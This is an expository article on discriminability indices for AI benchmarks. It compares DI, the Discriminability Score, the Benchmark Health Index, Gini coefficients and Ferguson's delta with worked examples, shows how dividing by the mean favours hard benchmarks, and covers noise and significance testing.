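# Discriminability Indices for AI Benchmarks: What a High Value Shows

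## What does it mean for a benchmark to separate models?

A discriminability index measures how well a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, separates one model from another. Benchmark developers report it to show that a new test is worth running, and people who review benchmarks use it to judge whether an old test is still useful. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Ferguson proposed a coefficient in 1949 for how well a test tells people apart. Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, revived it for health questionnaires. The versions for AI are recent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, introduced a "discriminability index", or DI, alongside a suite of logic problems. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, computed a "Discriminability Score" for fifteen existing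 benchmarks.

### Items, metrics and scores

A benchmark consists of items, each a single question or task, and a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adds a third element, the phenomenon that the score is meant to represent. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the items are grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

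The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Here is an invented benchmark of five items with a model set (the particular models under comparison) of four:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 40% |
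| D | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |

All four models solved item 1 and none solved item 5, so every difference in the last column comes from the other three items. Model A leads model B by one item. A did better on these five items, but it is much less certain that it would do better on five others of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

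### Why designers want separation

A benchmark cannot help people choose between models that all score alike on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were so close that they barely distinguished the models.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou illustrate the problem with three models from 2025. On the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. The top two differ by only two or three questions out of 500. On one of the researchers' own tasks, which asks for short proofs in propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 94% and DeepSeek 49%. A buyer choosing between Gemini and DeepSeek learns almost nothing from the MATH 500 scores but apparently a good deal from the logic scores. The two tests also rank Gemini and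 DeepSeek in opposite orders, so the logic task does more than magnify a difference already present in the MATH 500 scores.

A benchmark can still separate models when a few of them score very high. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare benchmarks to school exams. They say an exam is of little use if most students get an A, but it remains a good exam if it sorts students by skill, even when a handful ace it.

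More separation is not always better. Qian and colleagues point out that when a leading model and a much smaller one get nearly the same score, either the two have similar capabilities or the benchmark cannot tell them apart. Readers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Hankins requires a health questionnaire to distinguish people who differ in health and not to distinguish people who do not. A benchmark that spread equally capable models over forty points would fail the second requirement.

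### Spread, resolution and validity

Saying that a benchmark "separates models" can mean any of three things. It can mean that the scores are far apart (spread). It can also mean that the differences between scores are larger than the noise (resolution), where noise is variation unrelated to ability, such as variation from the choice of test items or from rerunning the test. The most ambitious meaning is that the better model scores higher because the score measures the ability it is said to measure (validity).

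These claims are easy to run together, and each can be true while the other two are false. Take two invented models, Strong and Weak, and stipulate that Strong really is the better programmer. Three invented coding benchmarks give these results:

| Benchmark | Items | Strong | Weak | Gap | Standard error of the gap | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick quiz | 10 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 21 points | spread |
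| Tutorial test | 20,000 | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 0.4 points | resolution |
| Careful test | 100 | 91% | 90% | 1 point | 4 points | validity |

The standard error is how much the gap between two models' scores would typically shift with a new draw of items, here treating the models' results as independent. By convention, a gap counts as more than noise if it is at least about twice its standard error.

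The models' scores on the quick quiz are far apart, but the gap is only two questions. The ranking is wrong, and ten new questions could easily reverse it. A reader who looked only at the gap would pick this quiz as the best of the three benchmarks.

On the tutorial test, by contrast, the gap is small but five times the standard error, so a new batch of items from the same source would almost certainly reproduce it. The gap nevertheless favours Weak, because the items come from a programming-tutorial website that was in Weak's training data but not Strong's, and Weak has memorised many of the solutions. This case is adapted from an example in Stanford's *Validity*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo (2026), in which a coding benchmark passes every check of internal consistency but measures memorisation. Adding items from the same website would not help,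 since it would only estimate the same misleading gap more precisely.

The careful test contains well-chosen programming problems, and Strong would lead by one point if the test had unlimited problems like these. But a hundred problems are too few to show a lead that small, so the scores are no reason to prefer Strong, even though it happened to come first.

Hankins would object to the last case, because he considers discrimination necessary for validity, though not sufficient. He argues that a questionnaire that misses real differences is unlikely to be valid. That seems right for a test that misses large differences. But Strong's advantage, though real, is tiny, and the careful test misses it because it has too few items, not because the items measure something else. Whether to call such a test "valid but imprecise" or "not yet valid" is mostly a matter of wording, and someone choosing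 a model needs more items either way.

No index computed from scores alone can establish validity, because swapping the names Strong and Weak in any row of the table leaves the size of the gap, its standard error and any index built from the two unchanged. Information about which model is better has to come from somewhere else.

Published definitions do not always respect this distinction. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark's "signal" as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, which sounds like validity, but calculates it as the largest difference between any two models' scores divided by the mean score, which is a measure of spread. The paper does separate spread from noise, and its experiments with small language models show why this matters. Scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, were close together but steady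 from one point in training to the next, while scores on the science questions of ARC-Challenge were further apart but fluctuated more. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well how often a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this considerably better, with a correlation of 0.79.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., November 2026) shows all three claims side by side. The researchers gave six models pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked which was likely to be picked, then which should be. Their metric, NDS, is the rate at which a model treats the candidates equally when deciding, minus the rate when predicting. They compared NDS with metrics from two older bias benchmarks, BBQ and BOLD, and counted how many of the fifteen pairs of models had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The ratios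 in the fifth column are recomputed from their figures.

| Metric | Items | Spread (standard deviation of the six scores) | Average standard error | Spread ÷ standard error | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 697 | 0.283 | 0.017 | about 17 | 13 of 15 |
| BBQ accuracy | 1,800 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 3 | 7 of 15 |
| BOLD regard | 1,000 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 1.1 | 0 of 15 |
| BOLD sentiment | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.6 | 0 of 15 |

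BOLD regard, which rates how favourably a model's text portrays a group, has four times the spread of BBQ accuracy but separates no pairs of models. The two metrics use different scales, which is another reason not to read much into spread alone. NDS is well ahead on resolution, although the counts also depend on how many items each benchmark has. Bhargava and colleagues do not make the third claim, that NDS measures something the other benchmarks miss. They write that their comparison shows only that NDS separates the six models. They are right to be careful, because NDS does not check whether a prediction is correct, and it gives a lower score to a model that declines to predict out of reasonable caution.

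Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity.

### Other uses of the same words

"Discriminability index" is also a standard name for d′ (read "d-prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d′ as the distance between the evidence distributions for signal and noise, in units of their spread. The usual estimate is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

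AI researchers use this sense too. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats an unsafe request as the signal, refusing it as a hit, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. A model that refused 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones would have a d′ of about 2.1. This value measures how well one model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. If six models all had a d′ of 2.1, each would be fairly good at spotting unsafe requests, but the test would not separate the models.

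Item discrimination belongs to a single question. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) gives the usual definition: the extent to which an item differentiates between high and low performers. In the five-item table above, items 2 and 3 do this perfectly, since A and B solved both and C and D solved neither. Yet a benchmark made of those two items alone would give A and B 100% each and C and D zero, leaving no way to choose between A and B. Good items do not guarantee that the whole test separates every pair. (A related trap is that educational testers often report an item's "difficulty" as the proportion of people who got it right, so that a high number means an easy item. Here, a difficult item is one that models rarely answer correctly.)

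A benchmark has discriminant validity when its scores do not correlate strongly with measures of a different ability. A reasoning benchmark lacks it if its scores correlate as closely with a memorisation benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark, however far apart the models' scores are. In *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, Hankins (2008) distinguishes discriminant validity from "test discrimination", the ability of a whole test to distinguish between individuals. Test discrimination is the closest precursor of the indices discussed here. In work on fairness, "discrimination" has its everyday meaning of unequal treatment, as in the title of the paper by Bhargava and colleagues.

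### A fact about the benchmark, the models, or both?

Papers usually report a discriminability index as if it were a fixed property of the benchmark, like the number of items. The central question is whether a high value is a fact about the benchmark, the models that happened to be tested, or the combination of the two.

In the five-item table, the range of scores depends on both the models and the items. With all four models, the best and worst scores are 60 points apart. With only B and C, the range on the same five items is 20 points. With all four models but without items 1 and 5, which either every model or no model solved, the range is 100 points. This example doesn't establish how much the models and the items each contribute in practice, or whether a value found with one set of models helps predict the value for another.

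Psychologists have faced the same issue with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. *A meta-analytic reliability generalization study of the Bedtime Procrastination Scale* follows the established view that reliability is a property of the scores from a particular group, not of the questionnaire. Akhtar and colleagues similarly define saturation in AI relative to the top models at a given time. The results of Bhargava and colleagues show how much a single model can affect separation. NDS separates 13 of 15 pairs with GPT-5.5 included and 8 of 10 without it, so all five pairs involving GPT-5.5 were separated.

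*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for compact models that handle both images and text, argues that its high discriminability is not due to a few very weak models stretching the scale. Its overall score separated 97.0% of the 861 pairs that 42 models can form, while single earlier benchmarks separated 44–80%. The range of its scores was also 99% wider than the range of the models' averages over fifteen earlier benchmarks, and among the top five commercial models it was 131% wider. Because every benchmark in the comparison was given the same models, the advantage over the older tests must come partly from the benchmark itself. But the 97.0% figure depends on how different the 42 models were to begin with, and the top-five result doesn't remove that dependence, because those five are among the 42.

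## How are discriminability indices calculated?

Most discriminability indices for AI benchmarks take a list of scores, one per model, and reduce it to a single number that measures their spread. Unlike a signal-to-noise ratio, these indices don't account for noise. They can give sharply different results for the same scores because of a few easily overlooked choices in their formulas.

Three invented benchmarks with three models each are enough to bring these choices out:

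| Benchmark | Scores (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| Easy | 70, 80, 90 | 80 |
| Crowded | 90.0, 90.5, 91.0 | 90.5 |

The gaps between scores are the same on the hard and easy benchmarks, but the scores fall in different parts of the scale. Scores on the crowded benchmark are also evenly spaced, with gaps one-twentieth as large.

### DI: the average gap between two models

The DI of Arkoudas and Batzoglou is the average difference in accuracy over all pairs of models. For n models with accuracies A₁ to Aₙ, each between 0 and 1:

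DI = (sum of |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The divisor is the number of pairs. On the hard benchmark the three gaps are 10, 10 and 20 points, which average 13.3, so DI is 0.133. The easy benchmark has the same gaps and the same DI. On the crowded benchmark the gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 point, so DI is 0.007.

Statisticians call this quantity the Gini mean difference. Its main advantage is that it is easy to interpret, since DI is the expected gap between the scores of two models picked at random. It also does not tend to grow simply because more models are added, unlike the range between the best and worst scores, which can only widen or stay the same. If the new models resemble the existing ones, the average gap stays roughly the same.

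Arkoudas and Batzoglou call a benchmark strongly saturated if its DI is below 0.05. They interpret values from 0.05 to 0.10 as early signs of compression, from 0.10 to 0.20 as healthy discrimination, and from 0.20 upwards as strong discrimination. They present these bands as practical guidelines rather than theoretical results. The label on the lowest band can mislead. If three models scored 0%, 1% and 2%, the benchmark would have a DI of 0.013 and count as "strongly saturated", even though it is far too hard for them.

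Arkoudas and Batzoglou's worked example is a proof-checking task with 300 short proofs. A model has to decide whether each proof is correct and, if it isn't, locate and classify the first error. The 24 models scored between 0.23 and 0.94, and the reported DI is about 0.27 (0.267 when recomputed from the paper's table of scores). This means that two of these models differ by 27 percentage points on average, which puts the DI in the "strong" band.

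### Why DI cannot get near 1

Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe DI as lying between 0 and 1. If some models got almost everything right and the rest got everything wrong, DI would come close to 1 only if there were just two models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that DI could come close to 1 only with such a split.

If one model's score varies while the others stay fixed, the total of its gaps to the others follows a curve that bends upwards, so that total is greatest when the model scores 0 or 1. This is true of every model, so when the total of all the gaps is as large as possible, every model scores either 0 or 1.

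Suppose k models score 1 and the other n − k score 0. Then k(n − k) pairs have a gap of 1 and all other pairs have a gap of 0. That product is largest when the models split evenly, which for an even number of models gives n²/4 pairs. Dividing by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives:

maximum DI = n ÷ (2(n − 1))

(For an odd number of models the same reasoning gives (n + 1) ÷ 2n.)

| Number of models | Highest possible DI | DI if scores run evenly from 0% to 100% |
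|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| very many | 0.50 | 0.33 |

So the proof-checking task's 0.27 is about half of what 24 models could possibly produce, not about a quarter.

A benchmark with the highest possible DI would also be undesirable. With 24 models, twelve would score 100% and the other twelve 0%, leaving 132 of the 276 pairs tied. If the scores instead ran in even steps from 0% to 100%, no two models would tie, but DI would be only 0.36. With 24 models, DI can exceed 0.36 only if scores cluster towards the two ends of the scale.

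The average can also hide bunching at lower DI values. If 24 scores ran in even steps from 0.23 to 0.94, DI would be 0.26, almost exactly the value for the proof-checking task. But the task's real scores are unevenly spaced, with the top seven models all between 0.89 and 0.94. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out this cluster, but they found it by looking at the scores, and DI alone would not have revealed it.

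### The Discriminability Score

Qian and colleagues combine two quantities in their Discriminability Score:

Discriminability Score = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, and dividing it by the mean gives the relative spread. The square root then lowers the result slightly for near-ties. If 80% of pairs of scores are more than two points apart, the index falls by only about 11%.

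On the hard benchmark, the standard deviation is 10, the mean is 20, and every pair of models is more than two points apart, so the score is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. On the easy benchmark, the score is 10 ÷ 80, or 0.125. On the crowded benchmark, no pair is two points apart, so the score is zero. Qian and colleagues consider values above 0.4 good differentiation and values below 0.2 minimal. By that standard, the hard benchmark differentiates models well and the easy one does so only minimally, even though the gaps between models are identical on both.

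(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The values that Qian and colleagues published match the population version, which divides by n, and which would give 0.41 and 0.10 instead. With their eleven models the two versions differ by about 5%, but with three models the choice matters.)

The two-point cut-off is useful because it keeps trivial differences between models from counting in a benchmark's favor. Qian and colleagues introduce this part of the formula as reflecting statistical significance, but the cut-off is two points no matter how many items a benchmark has. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, each problem changes the published score by 3.3 points, so a difference of one problem is enough to count two models as meaningfully different.

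With a fixed cut-off, small changes in model scores can also cause large jumps in the Discriminability Score. If three models score 90, 92 and 94, only one of the three pairs is more than two points apart. If they score 90, 92.1 and 94.2, all three pairs are, and the Discriminability Score is about 80% higher.

The Discriminability Score can exceed 1, although Qian and colleagues say it cannot. If ten of eleven models failed every item and one solved them all, the score would be about 1.35. Their 95% interval for AIME 2024 extends to 1.19. They add this score to two other measures to get an overall quality score for each benchmark, and they chose the scaling on the assumption that the Discriminability Score stays between 0 and 1. Discriminability can therefore add more to a very hard benchmark's overall score than they intended.

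### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports that companies publish with their models, and rated each benchmark on discrimination, remaining headroom and influence. The discrimination part consists of two numbers:

- Effective Differentiation Ratio (EDR) = the share of pairs whose gap exceeds 2% of the observed range
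- Robust Coefficient of Variation (RCV) = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ 100

The observed range is the difference between the best and worst scores. The RCV is the width of the middle 80% of the scores. Despite its name, it is not divided by the mean, as a coefficient of variation normally is.

For the hard and easy benchmarks, the range is 20 points, so a gap must exceed 0.4 points to count, and every pair passes. For the crowded benchmark, the range is 1 point and the threshold falls to 0.02 points, so every pair passes again and the share is still 1.0. The percentile gap, however, is 0.16 for the hard and easy benchmarks and only 0.008 for the crowded one, when calculated with the common method of interpolating between neighbouring scores.

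The EDR's threshold is a fraction of the spread between the best and worst models' scores, so multiplying every gap by the same factor leaves the EDR unchanged. The EDR therefore measures whether models bunch together relative to that spread. This is useful because an average gap can hide bunching. Zhu and colleagues describe the threshold as filtering out noise, but it can't do that, since noise does not shrink just because the models' scores are close together.

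The EDR carries very little information when there are few models. The best and worst models always pass the test as a pair, because the gap between them is the whole range. With three models, the share of pairs that pass can therefore only be two-thirds or 1 (unless all three tie), and it is two-thirds only when the middle model is almost level with one of the others. Zhu and colleagues require at least three models before they include a benchmark.

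To get a single discrimination score, they rescale each number across all the benchmarks in their collection and take a weighted sum. The February 2026 version of the index lists both numbers and the total for fourteen benchmarks. Working backwards from those figures, the total comes to roughly 0.52 times the EDR plus 0.68 times the RCV, which reproduces all fourteen totals to within 0.01. Applying the same weights to the invented benchmarks completes the comparison:

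| Index | Hard (10, 20, 30) | Easy (70, 80, 90) | Crowded (90.0, 90.5, 91.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.007 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| EDR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RCV | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| EDR and RCV combined (approximate) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The crowded benchmark's 0.53 is higher than the 0.49 that Zhu and colleagues give MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge on which the middle 80% of models span nearly 15 points. ZeroBench, a real benchmark of very difficult visual puzzles, also scores higher than MMLU-Pro. It gets 0.57 with a percentile gap of only 7 points, because its EDR is a perfect 1.0.

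In a later version of the index, which covers 117 models and 158 benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the threshold matters by varying it from 0.5% to 5% of the range. The overall ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. They conclude that the discrimination part captures a stable signal and is not an artefact of one threshold. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test shows only that the exact percentage makes little difference to an overall ranking in which discrimination is one of three parts. Every threshold they tried was still a percentage of the range, so the test could not have revealed the problem with the crowded benchmark, which would keep its perfect share at any threshold below 50%.

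One problem with a sum is that a high value on one quantity can make up for a low value on the other. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) chose a small suite from twelve tests of spatial and robotic reasoning by multiplying two quantities: how well a benchmark separates models and how much information it adds to the rest of the suite. They multiplied because they considered a benchmark that fails on either count not worth running. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety, security and privacy tests, combines discrimination with the stability of rankings through a harmonic mean, which is also zero when either part is zero. Qian and colleagues multiply as well, so the crowded benchmark scores zero, which seems the better result when its largest gap is one point.

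### Why dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks

The widest disagreement between DI and the Discriminability Score concerns the hard and easy benchmarks, and it comes entirely from the division by the mean. Qian and colleagues published the score of every model on every benchmark, so it is possible to see the same thing happen with real data. Their eleven models scored between 9.8% and 40.5% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and between 56.7% and 95.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In this table the Discriminability Scores are the published ones and the remaining figures are recomputed from the model scores:

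| | SuperGPQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 30.7 points | 38.3 points |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 points | 10.8 points |
| Mean | 26.4% | 86.8% |
| DI | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 51 of 55 | 44 of 55 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| EDR | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| RCV | 0.22 | 0.16 |

SuperGPQA's Discriminability Score is about three times ARC's because the score is divided by the mean, and SuperGPQA's mean is less than a third of ARC's. SuperGPQA also has fewer near-ties, which raises its score by 8% relative to ARC's, but its smaller standard deviation lowers it by 12%. Without the division by the mean, ARC would score slightly higher.

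ARC and SuperGPQA have similar spreads, but the division can also reverse the order of two benchmarks whose spreads differ widely. The models' scores span 46 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and 22 points on IFBench, an instruction-following test. DI, recomputed from the same tables, is 0.168 for DROP and 0.096 for IFBench. Yet the Discriminability Score is lower for DROP (0.20) than for IFBench (0.31), because the average model gets about 70% on DROP and only 23% on IFBench.

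The three benchmarks with discriminability above 0.4 (AIME 2024, OmniMath and OlympiadBench) are all difficult mathematics tests, and at least one model scored zero on each. Qian and colleagues list high discriminability as the first mark of a good benchmark and give these three as examples. They may well be good benchmarks, and model scores on each span more than 50 points, but their discriminability is higher than the others' partly because they are hard.

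The size of a relative difference in accuracy depends on whether one counts successes or errors. A model that goes from 10% to 20% doubles its successes but removes only a ninth of its errors, while one that goes from 80% to 90% increases its successes by an eighth but halves its errors. This is a problem for one argument for dividing, which is that relative differences are what matter.

The Discriminability Score therefore depends on whether a benchmark reports successes or failures. Recording error rates changes the hard benchmark's scores to 90, 80 and 70, which lowers its Discriminability Score from 0.5 to 0.125. The easy benchmark's rises from 0.125 to 0.5. In the real data, SuperGPQA would go from 0.34 to 0.12 and ARC from 0.11 to 0.73, even though the answers are the same. DI, the EDR and the RCV would not change.

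Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes more sense when scores come in units with no common maximum, such as money earned or steps completed. A standard deviation of 50 dollars can't be compared with one of 8 points until each is divided by its mean. Accuracy scores already share a scale from 0 to 100, so their standard deviations can be compared directly.

The same issue affects the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income and which some researchers now apply to model scores. It is closely related to DI:

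Gini coefficient = DI ÷ (2 × mean) × (n − 1)/n

For the invented benchmarks, the Gini coefficient is 0.22, 0.06 and 0.002, so it is also higher for the hard benchmark than for the easy one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou calculate it for their proof-checking task both by measuring the area under a curve (0.191) and by dividing DI by twice the mean (0.199). The small difference comes from the factor (n − 1)/n, which is 23/24 for their models, though they attribute it to approximation.

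Navasardyan and Davtyan use the Gini coefficient to measure how sharply a benchmark separates models. Two of their benchmarks, SAT and MindCube, have the same standard deviation of 11.7 points, but their Gini coefficients are 0.097 and 0.153, largely because the mean score is 69 on SAT and 42 on MindCube. This dependence on the mean also decided which benchmark they picked first. They chose RefSpatial-Bench, which has the highest Gini coefficient (0.343), although Where2Place has a larger standard deviation (19.8 points against 18.1). The choice probably did little harm, since the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order.

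Navasardyan and Davtyan intentionally penalise benchmarks that are close to their ceiling. A benchmark on which models already average 80% will probably be useful for less time than one on which they average 30%, which matters to someone assembling a suite to last several years. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, by contrast, prefer a moderate Gini coefficient to a higher one, because an extreme value means that only the very best models can do the task at all.

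If both separation and difficulty matter, it seems clearer to report them as two numbers. *AutoBencher* (2024), a system that automatically searches for useful new benchmarks, defines difficulty as the lowest error rate any model achieves and measures separability on its own. *The Measure of All Measures* also has separate metrics for hardness and separability. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) also separates the two, measuring separability as the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. This gives 0.067 for both the hard and the easy benchmark and 0.003 for the crowded one.

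That last paper reports the numbers separately. Its machine-learning and corporate-finance benchmarks had the highest separability but only the second-highest difficulty among the tests it compared, and its personal-finance benchmark was the other way round. A single merged figure would have hidden this. When a paper gives only a merged figure, readers need the mean score to interpret it. *Cetvel* (2025), a Turkish-language benchmark, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.039 for its natural-language-inference tasks and suggests that they are of limited use for telling models apart. A value that low could mean that the scores are very close together, or that they are moderately close and also high.

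### How much one stray model counts

The measures also disagree in the table for SuperGPQA and ARC. ARC has the larger standard deviation, the two have almost the same DI, and SuperGPQA has a much higher RCV. None of these measures divides by the mean, so dividing by the mean can't explain the disagreement.

Most of ARC's spread comes from one model, the smallest DeepSeek model in the set, which scored 56.7%, 21 points below the next weakest. The standard deviation squares each model's distance from the mean, which gives distant models extra weight, and this model accounts for 71% of ARC's variance (the square of the standard deviation). DI uses unsquared distances between models, and this model's gaps to the other ten make up 54% of the total. This supports Arkoudas and Batzoglou's claim that DI tends to be more robust to outliers than the standard deviation, but 54% is still a lot for one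 model out of eleven. With eleven models, the 10th and 90th percentiles fall on the second-lowest and second-highest scores, so the RCV leaves out the DeepSeek model's score.

Trimming the extremes suits Zhu and colleagues' data, since scores copied from many companies' reports are likely to include some odd ones. But it can also discard the score of a model that does far better than the rest. If ten models score 5% on a new benchmark and an eleventh scores 60%, the benchmark's RCV is zero, as if it could not separate any of them. Its DI is 0.10, at the lower edge of what Arkoudas and Batzoglou call healthy, and its Discriminability Score is about 0.67, which Qian and colleagues would call good.

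## How much of the separation is more than noise?

DI, the Discriminability Score and the Benchmark Health Index do not account for noise. Ferguson's delta, the 1949 index from psychological testing, has the same weakness, which health researchers argued about in 2008 and 2009.

### Ferguson's delta

Delta treats two people as distinguished if their scores differ at all, and compares the number of distinguished pairs with the most that the scale allows. Suppose n people (or models) take a test of k items marked right or wrong, and fᵢ of them get i items right. Then:

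δ = (k + 1)(n² − Σfᵢ²) ÷ (k × n²)

The sum Σfᵢ² is large when many people share a score. Delta is 0 if everyone gets the same score and 1 if every possible score is equally common. Hankins extended the formula to questionnaires with m possible answers per item by replacing k with k(m − 1). In one of his examples, ten people answer a single question on a five-point scale. If their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, delta is 0.925. If eight of them answer 1 and the other two answer 3 and 5, delta is 0.425.

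Hankins wanted a separate index because reliability can miss this kind of bunching. He compared two ways of scoring a mental-health questionnaire that 14,761 people filled in. Their reliability was almost identical (0.88 and 0.89), but delta was 0.96 for the finer scoring and 0.73 for the coarser one, which gave more than half the people the lowest possible score.

Delta is less informative about AI benchmarks. It equals the share of pairs that are not tied, multiplied by (n − 1)/n and by (k + 1)/k. A health questionnaire has few possible scores and often thousands of respondents, so ties are common and their number is informative. A benchmark usually has many more items than models, so ties are rare. Delta also treats a gap of one item the same as a gap of forty. If the hard, easy and crowded benchmarks from the previous section had 200 items each, all three would have a delta of 0.67, the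 highest possible value for three models.

The main objection is that delta counts differences caused by measurement error as distinctions. *Understanding Ferguson's δ* (Terluin, Knol and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with thirty imaginary people whose true scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, giving a delta of 1. When the paper added random errors with a standard deviation of one point, delta barely changed (it comes to 0.98 when recomputed from the paper's figures). Some people with the same true score now had different scores, and one person had overtaken another whose true score was higher, but delta counts both cases as successes.

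Hankins had already replied in 2008 to Norman, an earlier critic who made the same point. Hankins argued that delta supplements reliability and validity and makes sense only for a test that has both. He also suggested adjusting delta to count only differences too large to be error.

The first part of this defence is weak. The imaginary test had a reliability of 0.86, which is good by the usual standards, yet delta still counted errors as distinctions. One of Hankins's own examples also shows the danger of relying on delta. When he shortened an eight-item numeracy test to the four items that gave the highest delta, delta rose from 0.92 to 0.95, but reliability fell from 0.76 to 0.51, which he called unacceptable.

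His suggested adjustment is more promising. Terluin and colleagues tried it on their imaginary test, where only gaps above 3.24 points could be attributed to real differences with 95% confidence. Ignoring smaller gaps changed delta a lot, and they wrote that they did not know what the adjusted number meant. A fairly natural interpretation is that it reflects how many pairs of people the test can distinguish with confidence.

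The adjustment would not address their other objection, that delta depends heavily on who takes the test. The same depression scale had a delta of 0.295 among 3,852 employees, most of whom had no symptoms, and 0.977 among 177 patients with depressive symptoms.

### Thirty problems and a two-point threshold

The Discriminability Score's two-point threshold is a similar adjustment, but it is the same for every benchmark. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a difference of one problem (3.3 points) exceeds the threshold. The standard error of an accuracy p on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a model that scores 50% on AIME, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, nearly three times the one-problem difference.

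Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem, independently of each other. They would tie only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, they would be at least one problem apart, and the threshold would count them as different.

On a benchmark with 10,000 items, by contrast, the standard error at 50% is half a point. A gap of 1.9 points would be strong evidence of a real difference, but it would fall below the threshold. The threshold is therefore much too lenient for small benchmarks and can be too strict for large ones.

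### Testing each pair

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s. Their tests use a set of queries in place of items, and a system that does well on one set may do badly on another. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, measured how often a comparison between two systems came out differently on different sets of queries. They concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. They also found that some metrics need more queries than others. Precision at 30 documents, the share of the first 30 results that are relevant, had about twice the error rate of average precision, which also accounts for the order of the results.

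The swap method, which Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, introduced two years later, works as follows:

1. Split the topics at random into two halves.
2. See which of two systems scores higher on each half.
3. Repeat this for many splits and many pairs of systems, and record how often the winner changes.

The result is an error rate for each size of gap and each number of topics. If systems three points apart on 25 topics swap places 20% of the time, a three-point lead on 25 topics is weak evidence. Voorhees and Buckley found higher error rates than they had expected. The method uses only half of the topics at a time, so they could measure error rates directly only for sets of up to 25 topics and had to extrapolate to larger sets.

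*Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) replaced the swaps with a significance test for each pair of systems. The test takes the difference between the two systems on each topic and shifts these differences so that they average zero, as they would if the systems were equally good. It then draws many new topic sets from the shifted differences and counts how often chance produces a gap as extreme as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the gap is significant at the 0.05 level. The metric's discriminative power is the share of pairs with a significant gap.

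In *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007), Sakai applied this to all 105 pairs of 15 systems for searching Chinese documents. He scored the same results with twelve versions of four metrics. Discriminative power ranged from 68% to 76% at the 0.05 significance level and from 47% to 65% at the stricter 0.01 level. The choice of level made at least as much difference as the choice of metric, so a share of separated pairs means little unless the level is reported with it.

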